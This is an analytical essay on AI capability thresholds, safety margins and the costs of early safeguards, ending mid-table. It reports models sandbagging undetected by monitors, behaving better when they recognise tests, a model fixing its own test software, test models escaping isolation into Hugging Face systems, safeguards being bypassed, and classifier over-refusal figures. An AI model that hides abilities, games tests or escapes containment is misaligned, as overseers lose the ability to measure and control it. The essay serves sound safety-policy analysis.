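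OpenAI used almost the same words about definitive evidence when it released GPT-5 that August. A year later, in August 2026, it was still "treating" new models as High in biology. Within two months of each other, two companies with similar thresholds but different tests had found that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. This suggests that the difficulty lies more in the question than in either company's methods.

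### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and AI research

Anthropic said it could still rule out its threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it warned that confidently ruling out this threshold, and a higher one for weapons, was "becoming increasingly difficult". It repeated the warning for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

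Anthropic had set scores on automated tests below which it could easily rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. On one test, it made computer code run 427 times faster, compared with a cutoff of 300 times, which represented 40 hours of human work, according to the media company SmarterX. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on staff members' impressions of how the model handled long, complex projects, and on a survey of 16 employees.

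None of the 16 staff surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher with the tools then available or expected soon. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools, which was a real possibility, since an experimental set of tools had more than doubled the model's performance on one test. The survey is also weak evidence. By the formula for harmless doses, 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17 percent of staff holding the opposite view, and all 16 worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

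Anthropic also disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to fix problems in the software that tested Opus 4.6. It didn't think this had distorted the results, but acknowledged that a model with hidden aims could exploit such an arrangement.

Anthropic then did most of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. The model already had level 3 security. The other requirement was a written case that identified the risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that complying would not depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. This is a good use of the rule when the safeguard adds little burden, because a company that adopts the safeguard anyway has less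 reason to argue about whether its model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* from the same month rated the risk from automated research as very low. In May METR (2026), an outside reviewer that had seen some unpublished material, concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating and criticised the rigour of the argument. Anthropic has since moved to a much higher threshold for automated research, so nobody has had to decide whether Opus 4.6 or its successors crossed the old one.

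### Astra and cyberattacks

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests. It had rated none of its earlier models above High.

OpenAI moved tests of Astra into isolated environments, restricted its network access and began monitoring everything it did as an agent. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. Anthropic had avoided a similar pause with Opus 4 by preparing one model ahead.

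On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

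Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

OpenAI released the model two days later, with stronger protections against misuse and tighter limits on who could use its advanced cyber abilities. It judged that these safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release.

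The cannot-rule-out rule did not give OpenAI much warning. Unless training in August added the decisive abilities, Astra had crossed the threshold between one set of tests and the next, before the company first raised the alarm. The rule did let OpenAI put stronger controls in place 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. A developer that wants safeguards to start before a model reaches the threshold still needs frequent tests and a buffer for overshoot.

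### Why cyber capability was easier to confirm

| Determination | Basis for the decision | Later outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, biology, May 2025 | Could not rule out a crossing | Still uncertain nine months later |
| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | No definitive evidence, so a precaution | Newer models still had the precautionary rating 13 months later |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AI research, February 2026 | Ruled out, mainly on staff judgement | METR found the supporting argument inadequate |
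| Astra, cybersecurity, August 2026 | Could not rule out a crossing | OpenAI confirmed a crossing in 25 days |

Cyber testers can try a model's attacks on real software. A browser on an isolated computer is the same program people use elsewhere, and an attack on it either works or fails. If it works, the testers can report the flaw without anyone getting hurt. Biology testers have to use harmless stand-ins and then argue about how well success with those carries over to real threats. The research group Epoch AI found that models quickly reach top scores on the public biology tests, and that it is hard to say what those scores mean for the real risk.

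The thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers what a model can do without human help, so testers need only the model and a target. A single working attack is strong evidence, but the threshold requires success against many critical systems, so someone still has to judge whether a few targets are representative. The biology thresholds cover how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Measuring that requires a control group and enough participants to average out differences in skill and luck.

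Those trials are slow. The one with 153 novices took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR's post recommends running such trials about twice a year alongside quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

Astra's case was also resolved quickly because the experts found a working attack. If they had found none, OpenAI could not have concluded that Astra was incapable of one, since better tools or more time might have produced it. So cyber tests can show within weeks that a model in the grey zone has crossed the threshold, but they are much less useful for showing that it has not.

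Ruling out a threshold may become harder still. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. But if a model can hide an ability, a low score no longer shows that the ability is missing. A developer that applied the rule strictly would then have to keep the safeguards on for every model capable of hiding abilities this way, whatever it scored.

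## Can a safety margin be calculated for an AI system?

A developer can calculate part of a safety margin by measuring how much a model gains from better tools and how far its models advance between tests, and can leave room for both. But nobody has yet calculated where the danger line lies for an AI system, so there is no firm point from which to measure the margin.

### Ten times below what?

Toxicologists can divide a dose of 5 milligrams by ten to get half a milligram, and they usually have data on how harm rises with dose. AI developers mostly work with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark score has no unit, and how harm rises with the score is unknown.

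Suppose serious harm begins with a model that scores 60 percent on a cyber benchmark. A tripwire "ten times below" that level could be a score of 6 percent, a score of 13 percent (a tenth of the odds of success), or a score of 60 percent on tasks that take an expert a tenth as long. Quite different models would trigger these tripwires, and nothing in the benchmark favors one of them over the others.

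Combining benchmarks doesn't make a percentage safety margin meaningful. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one number, and Anthropic calculates its own version. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) take two scores from Anthropic's published charts: about 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. The 16-point difference is meaningful, but the index has an arbitrary zero, like the Celsius scale, so a margin of 10% of 161 points would have no meaning.

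The missing response curve is a bigger problem. Anterola and colleagues also compare models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps.

| Model | Released | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
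| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Going from 11 steps to 16 made no visible difference to the number of complete attacks, but going from 16 to 22 made a large difference. A developer with only the first two rows could not have predicted this. Even the average of 22 steps is ambiguous, because one of the two models that reached it completed three times as many attacks as the other. With ten attempts each, that gap may be partly chance.

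Some quantities, such as cost, do have a natural zero. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Magic, an AI company, sets one of its thresholds at a tenfold cut in what it costs a malicious expert to discover unknown software flaws. A tripwire at a threefold cut would have a clear meaning, but someone would still have to measure the cost with and without the model and show that a threefold cut is harmless.

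### Effective compute as a substitute

Effective compute, the scale behind Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, also has a true zero, so "a sixth as much" is a definite amount. But it measures what went into a model, not the capabilities that harm depends on. Koessler and colleagues call plain training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk", and adjusting it for better training methods corrects only one of its faults.

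One number cannot describe skills that advance at different speeds. An analysis that Anterola and colleagues cite put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks, but found its advantage at finding flaws less clear.

Effective compute also leaves out the computing power used to run a finished model. On the 32-step network, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, which limits how much text a model may process and produce. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. A well-funded attacker can therefore get more out of a model than would be expected from its training compute.

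### Measuring what the margin must cover

A larger token budget is one source of the elicitation gap, and teamwork between agents is another. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. The wording of a prompt also matters. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of researchers who improved one model's answers by offering it a $300,000 tip.

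These gains depend on the task and the user, so a developer cannot measure the gap once and reuse the number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a frontier system's capabilities vary with its context, prompts, tools and interactions with other systems. Some of those tools will not exist yet when the developer runs the test.

The overshoot between tests has also grown. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out 61 days apart, and in that time Anthropic's best result on the 32-step network went from no complete attacks to six in ten. The gain on Anthropic's index was 9 points, which would have taken about 200 days at the 2024 pace, based on Anterola and colleagues' estimate of the trend. A developer that set its testing schedule by the old trend would have allowed for less than a third of the change.

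Release dates also understate the overshoot, because companies use models internally before releasing them. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise long before then, and that outside testers should have the same access as employees.

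The hardest error to allow for comes from models that recognise tests. In its pre-release testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months (Chow, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, 2026).

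A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. Tests of Fable 5.2 could therefore make it look better behaved than it is in use.

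By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

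Both experiments measured how models behave, not the most they can do. For a capability tripwire, the dangerous error is a score that is too low. A cautious developer would allow for the full size of that error and would not reduce the allowance because the score might instead be too high. The size of the error is hard to estimate because developers can't measure an ability that a model hides well.

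### Adding up the margin

The buffer, measured in effective compute, should equal the growth between tests multiplied by the growth during testing and by the elicitation gap. An elicitation gap worth a doubling would therefore have pushed the total past Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

| Growth between tests | Growth during testing | Elicitation gap | Buffer needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x | 1.5x | None | 6x |
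| 4x | 1.5x | 2x | 12x |
| 4x | 1.5x | 4x | 24x |
| 2x | 1.5x | 2x | 6x |

The elicitation gap is a bias, so the calculation includes it in full. As the last row shows, the less burdensome remedy is to space tests half as far apart on this scale, which makes a sixfold buffer enough again.

A developer who wanted to fill in the third column could test an older model with the best available tools, then find a newer model that does equally well without them. If the newer model has three times the effective compute, the tools are worth a threefold increase in effective compute. This method works for any task that testers can safely run, but each kind of tool would need new measurements, and a 4.3-fold gain on a benchmark can't be entered in the table directly as 4.3.

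Every row assumes that the developer knows the effective compute at which harm begins. If that estimate might be three times too high, a buffer of 12 must grow to 36. The measurements above can't establish whether that extra factor should be three or ten.

### Starting from acceptable harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of risk. To do this, analysts build a risk model, which traces the routes from a capability to harm. They use it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable level, and set the threshold there. They can also use the model to estimate which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

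The method lets people compare spending on different dangers. But the risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low ones. Somebody also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds without determining them mechanically.

Other industries provide some limits to start from. In UK nuclear power, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A hundredfold gap between the two limits is common, and Anderson-Samways and colleagues apply it to AI. They cite a survey in which the highest tolerable frequency for accidents that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from 1 in 10,000 per year to 1 in 10 billion per year. They tentatively suggest that companies start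 their fourth safety level within that range and their third at a risk 100 times lower. With the most lenient limit, a model would reach level 4 at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and level 3 at 1 in a million, both before safeguards.

They prefer absolute limits because a relative limit can move. In 2023, Anthropic tentatively set its level 4 threshold for misuse at the point where AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. By one estimate, the yearly risk of a bioweapons disaster without AI is more than 1 percent, so AI could have added about a hundred times as much risk as the most lenient limit allows before reaching level 4. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk from other sources, the threshold would rise too.

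"A hundred times lower" has a clear meaning for a probability, but how much warning it gives depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. If each new model multiplied the risk by ten, level 3 would start two models ahead of level 4. If the risk rose as abruptly as complete attacks did on the 32-step network, one model might pass both levels. A yearly risk of 1 in a million also has to come from a risk model, because confirming it by observation would take three million years without a catastrophe, by the rule of 3/*n*.

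### A risk model for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues built one in July 2026, in an attempt to find minimum thresholds that every company could share. For each type of attack,

expected yearly harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it.

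The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides this among ten types of attack. For ransomware against large companies, it assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 percent success rate and $4 million in harm per success, which makes $100 billion. It also assumes that public access to Mythos Preview would add 10 percent more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 percent of these would succeed, as on the simulated network. This would mean 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion more harm a year.

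The ten types total $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage at which SB 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because most of their total comes from many small crimes. They also adjust the result for who can use the model.

| Who has access | Added harm per year | Range from uncertainty about total cybercrime |
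| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, with the model's weights | $136 billion | $27 billion to $272 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $68 billion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39 billion | $8 billion to $79 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.3 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.6 billion |
| Company staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

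To get below $1 billion, the company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what public release would give them. This is a useful target for safeguards because an auditor could try to measure whether vetting and monitoring achieve it. The low figure for vetted customers is based on guesses, which no audit has tested, about how often criminals get through.

The model leaves out how AI helps defenders. Even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, about $18 billion would remain. On the other hand, the estimate may be too low because it applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If the success rate of existing ransomware gangs also rose from 50 to 60 percent, the added harm from ransomware would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

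A more serious problem is that the total hardly depends on the capability the threshold is supposed to measure. The calculation gives $55.9 billion with GPT-5.5's 20 percent success rate on the simulated network, and still gives $49.9 billion with a success rate of zero, because the assumed increase in phishing and simple fraud stays the same. On these figures, AI models had passed $1 billion long before any of them completed the simulated attack, so the calculation cannot show where on that test to set the threshold.

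Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their threshold differently. They propose stronger safeguards as soon as a model completes the whole 32-step attack even once within a budget of 100 million tokens. No model had done so before 2026, so they regard the first success as a real change in what AI can do. A completed attack is also hard to dispute. In April 2026 the rule would have applied to both GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High, and Mythos Preview, which did better but whose developer had no cyber threshold in its policy.

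This puts the tripwire at the first visible sign of a capability, with no margin below it. To prevent a fluke from triggering the safeguards, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval the rule uses, a single success in any number of attempts meets that condition. Missing a capable model is the greater danger. A model that completes the attack 20 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers who want a 95 percent chance of catching a model with a 5 percent success rate need 59 attempts, as many as the readings in the reactor example.

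### Why biology gets no number

The formula is the same for biological weapons, with harm measured in deaths instead of dollars, but Anterola and colleagues don't put numbers into it. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for a complete attack, and h is hypothetical. Analysts can correct a bad estimate of ransomware attempts with the next year's data, but for biology they would have only expert opinion and no outcomes to check it against.

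One analysis divides an attack into six stages: choosing an agent, acquiring it, enhancing it, preparing it for use, delivering it and evading detection. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. A model that doubles the chance at one stage doubles the overall chance, but one that doubles it at five stages raises the overall chance 32-fold. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps only with information or also with physical work.

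The existing tests mostly cover information. On a test of practical virology knowledge, leading models scored about 52 percent and experts about 22 percent, but this doesn't show that the models can help someone through the laboratory stages. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Opus 4 raised their scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that the company uses as a signal. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The groups were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may both be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and underperformed.

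Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also make the danger look too small. If an attacker has three independent ways to acquire a material, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. Laboratory automation may also be weakening the physical barriers that now keep the overall chance low.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that a defensible threshold would need a test that covers every stage, that several groups have validated and that the best models have not already mastered. No such test exists. They would like to use a rule that triggers when experts estimate a large enough gain at the physically difficult stages, but they leave it unused until someone has collected those estimates.

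### A speed test for AI research

Automated AI research could cause harm in more than one way, so Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the speed of progress. The threshold is crossed when progress is at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

They chose it as a minimum that leading companies had already accepted. At Anthropic's doubled pace, a developer makes two years of progress in one year. At OpenAI's fivefold pace, a developer makes 15 months of progress in three months, if OpenAI's "several months" means three. In both cases the developer ends up one year ahead of the trend.

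Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The newer rate is 2.66 times the earlier one, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. The scores are approximate, but even if all four were wrong by a point in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be only about 3.4.

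This calculation is usable because it needs only differences between scores, never a ratio of two scores, but it sets a very lenient safety threshold. A developer that kept up Mythos Preview's pace for about seven months would also end up a year ahead of the trend, without triggering the fivefold rule. The rule also measures only past progress. By the time it triggers, the developer's models have gained at least 20 points, more than the difference between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and the newest model has not yet contributed to the next one. Anterola and colleagues present the rule as a floor, and a company that wanted a margin would have to choose a lower multiple.

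### Are such numbers worth having?

An obvious objection is that the result looks more precise than it is. Anterola and colleagues give a central estimate of $67.90 billion, although the total cybercrime figure it relies on could be off by a factor of five in one direction and two in the other. They also chose the inputs for the ten types of attack to add up to that total. They warn against basing a release decision on these values without independent validation, but a reader who sees only the central estimate may take it for a measurement.

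Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative despite the uncertainty, "so that we know when we are approaching them". They found that many existing cyber thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence. To show the uncertainty openly, they recommend Bayesian networks, models that link uncertain quantities and update all of them as evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing, where there is plenty of evidence.

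The better argument for numbers is that other people can check them. Anterola and colleagues published every input to the cyber model, so readers can see that it gives almost $50 billion for an AI model that never completes the simulated attack. A company that describes its margin only as "appropriate" has made a similar judgement, but nobody else can check it for mistakes. Still, a published number deserves weight only where the conclusion holds across the whole range of plausible inputs. The cyber estimate for public access stays above $1 billion even with the lowest figure for total cybercrime, but the estimate for vetted customers would pass $1 billion if criminals got through the vetting about three times as often as assumed.

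## What does triggering too early cost?

Safeguards cost the same whether or not the model behind them is dangerous, so a developer can measure the direct cost of a trigger without knowing whether it came early. An early trigger can also reduce people's trust, give a company reasons to slant its own findings, and misdirect effort. These effects are much harder to measure.

### Computing, refusals and delays

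Anthropic has greatly reduced the share of traffic that its classifiers for weapons-related content refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's public chat service. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. When the same method also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

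In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the latest version alongside live traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. That is about a third lower than the 0.073 percent they give for their own version of the previous system. Comparing it with the 0.38 percent in the earlier paper would suggest a larger fall, of 87 percent. The extra computing fell much further, to 3.5 percent of what the previous system needed. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the remainder at about 1 percent of the computing needed to run the model. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A detector that uses very little computing checks the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a classifier that uses more.

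Even if a classifier refuses only one query in 2,000, nearly all of its refusals may be mistakes. Suppose one query in a million is a real attempt to make a weapon, and the classifier catches it. The classifier also blocks 499 other queries in that million. Those mistakes mostly affect people with a professional interest in the subject, and Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions.

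Anthropic accepted far more mistakes with a newer model. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August the company narrowed the classifier, which cut the number of diverted biology questions by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 still diverted questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so drug developers could not use it for their work.

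The classifiers have their own safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If a cautious tripwire activates a cautious classifier, users are affected by both margins, because the classifier may start before it is needed and then block harmless requests.

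In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its own models added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work being monitored, though the figure varied a lot between kinds of work. Detectors check every token a model produces, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious by reading the model's reasoning and actions. The company also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Some safety research had to wait too, although OpenAI moved that work to its new, more secure systems first.

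Triggering too early can directly reduce safety, because defenders who can't use a model may leave flaws unfixed that attackers can exploit with another model. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intended, and that they might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

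On 12 June 2026, the United States put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off everybody, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, users lost access to Fable 5 because of an ability that was already available in other models.

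### Crying wolf

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy, worries more about credibility. He expects that a company pausing alone in the grey zone and trying to raise the alarm would look deluded. Its rivals would carry on, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a pause in other circumstances, but he doesn't want a company to promise one in advance.

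GovAI sees more value in a pause, which would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have pushed others to act. A published report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would not have the same effect. However, GovAI had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Nobody has tested how false alarms affect an AI company, but researchers have studied how they affect people who receive a lot of them. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared places with high and low recent shares of false alarms, allowing for other differences. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more. They concluded that forecasters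 could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer tornadoes.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) came to a different view in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their impression of the false-alarm rate did not correlate with the real rate in their county. The real rate also did not predict whether they took shelter. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to say they took protective action.

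The casualty study measures actual harm, but counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the study did not control for. The surveys rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and people often say they behave better than they do. I doubt either result settles the question, but deaths are better evidence than self-reports, so the effect is probably real for tornadoes.

The effects of unnecessary alarms are easier to study in hospitals because researchers can film how staff respond. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time in a children's hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. No action was needed for 87 percent of the alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard from a patient in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse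 took to respond to the next one. The study doesn't establish that the alarms caused the delay, because a busy nurse might be slower for other reasons.

In a later video study at a children's hospital, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) found that nurses typically took about 10 minutes to respond to an alarm, but only about 1 minute if it signalled a potentially fatal heart rhythm. Even with many useless alarms on the ward, nurses still responded quickly to those they had reason to take seriously.

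The storm and hospital studies support a worry about frequent false alarms, but AI companies have raised only a handful of alarms of any kind. The studies also concern alarms that soon prove true or false. A family in a shelter knows within an hour or so whether the tornado came. After nine months, nobody knew whether Claude Opus 4 had needed its safeguards. Karnofsky fears that people will dismiss an alarm the first time they hear it because they can't see the evidence, and none of these studies test that.

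His argument also applies only to some triggers. When Anthropic switched on the classifiers for Opus 4, it asked nothing of governments or competitors, so it had little credibility to lose if the model turned out to be harmless. A developer that pauses to persuade the rest of the industry to stop risks far more credibility.

### Reasons not to declare

A company that has promised to do something painful when it reaches a threshold has an incentive to conclude that it hasn't reached the threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic used this as one of its arguments for loosening its policy. Under the old version, declaring that it had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

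Anthropic's next level of security would have had to keep out state-backed thieves. Karnofsky, who was inside the company, thought it could not achieve this in the time available without stopping development, possibly for years. He says he felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track to be good enough, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

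This account comes from one person who wanted the policy changed, and he describes pressure without giving a case where it changed a decision. His account is still believable, because thresholds described in words leave so much room for judgement. It also fits the decisions on record. Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 without proof that they were needed, when it had them ready.

A harsher response can lead to a later trigger. On the invented scale, suppose a developer's written tripwire is at 50 and the best guess for the danger line is 70. If the required response is a classifier, staff may be willing to declare the tripwire crossed at the first sign that the model is near 50. If it is a year's pause, they may ask for one more test, and then another, until the model is at 62. The real margin is then 8, rather than the 20 in the document.

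An escape clause doesn't solve the problem, because it shifts the pressure to a different judgement. Anthropic's old policy let it weaken its safeguards if competitors weren't taking similar precautions. GovAI points out that a company relying on such a clause has a reason to argue that its model adds little to total risk, even when it adds a lot.

GovAI preferred that Anthropic admit what it would not do. Anthropic lost some trust by dropping its promise, and the risk reports that partly replaced the promise still depend largely on the company's own account of itself. But staff have less reason to play down a high risk if they can report it without shutting down the business.

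### Safeguards for the wrong threat

A developer knows less about a threat the further ahead it prepares. Anthropic's level 3 security concentrated on preventing theft of model weights. Karnofsky thinks its limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. He is also unsure whether blocking help with a narrow set of weapons was worth all the effort, though he credits the company's policy with getting it done.

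Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, models it was testing for offensive cyber skills escaped their isolated environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts code and AI models. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist said they had underestimated what it could do.

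The breach resulted from a failure to act in time, so it doesn't justify waiting. It does suggest that early spending is better directed at protections that work against many threats, such as isolating test systems, than at a detailed defence against one predicted attack.

### How often do early alarms prove false?

These costs matter more if early action usually turns out to have been unnecessary. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), written for the European Environment Agency, is the largest attempt to check. It collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms about health or the environment. A case counted as a real false alarm only if a government had regulated the risk as a precaution and later evidence showed that the regulation was unnecessary.

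Only four of the 88 cases met the test for a false alarm: the US response to swine flu in 1976, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin and on irradiated food, and the alarm over southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled the question, no government had regulated anything, or the regulation had replaced one risk with another.

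Of those four, all but swine flu had mainly economic costs. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Hansen and Tickner note that the programme caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

The review shows that critics' lists of false alarms were mostly wrong, but four out of 88 is not an estimate of how often precautionary rules prove unnecessary. Estimating that would require a sample of all such rules, including those no critic complained about.

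The count of false alarms may also be too low. Once a government bans a substance, people stop using it and researchers lose much of their reason to study it, so an unnecessary ban can stay in the "not yet settled" group for decades. AI has the same problem, since Anthropic stopped running its most expensive biology trial on models that already had the safeguards. Regulators have also often waited for a lot of evidence before acting. A record with few false alarms may mean they acted late, in which case it is weak evidence of how many false alarms to expect from a tripwire set well below the first sign of harm.

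I think the review is good reason not to assume an alarm was false just because no disaster followed, but it is weak evidence about how many AI triggers will turn out to be too early.

### What the trigger sets off

The range of costs in the 2026 record is enormous, and most of it comes from the choice of response.

| Response | Example | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow classifiers | Anthropic's latest version | About 1% more computing, and one query in 2,000 flagged |
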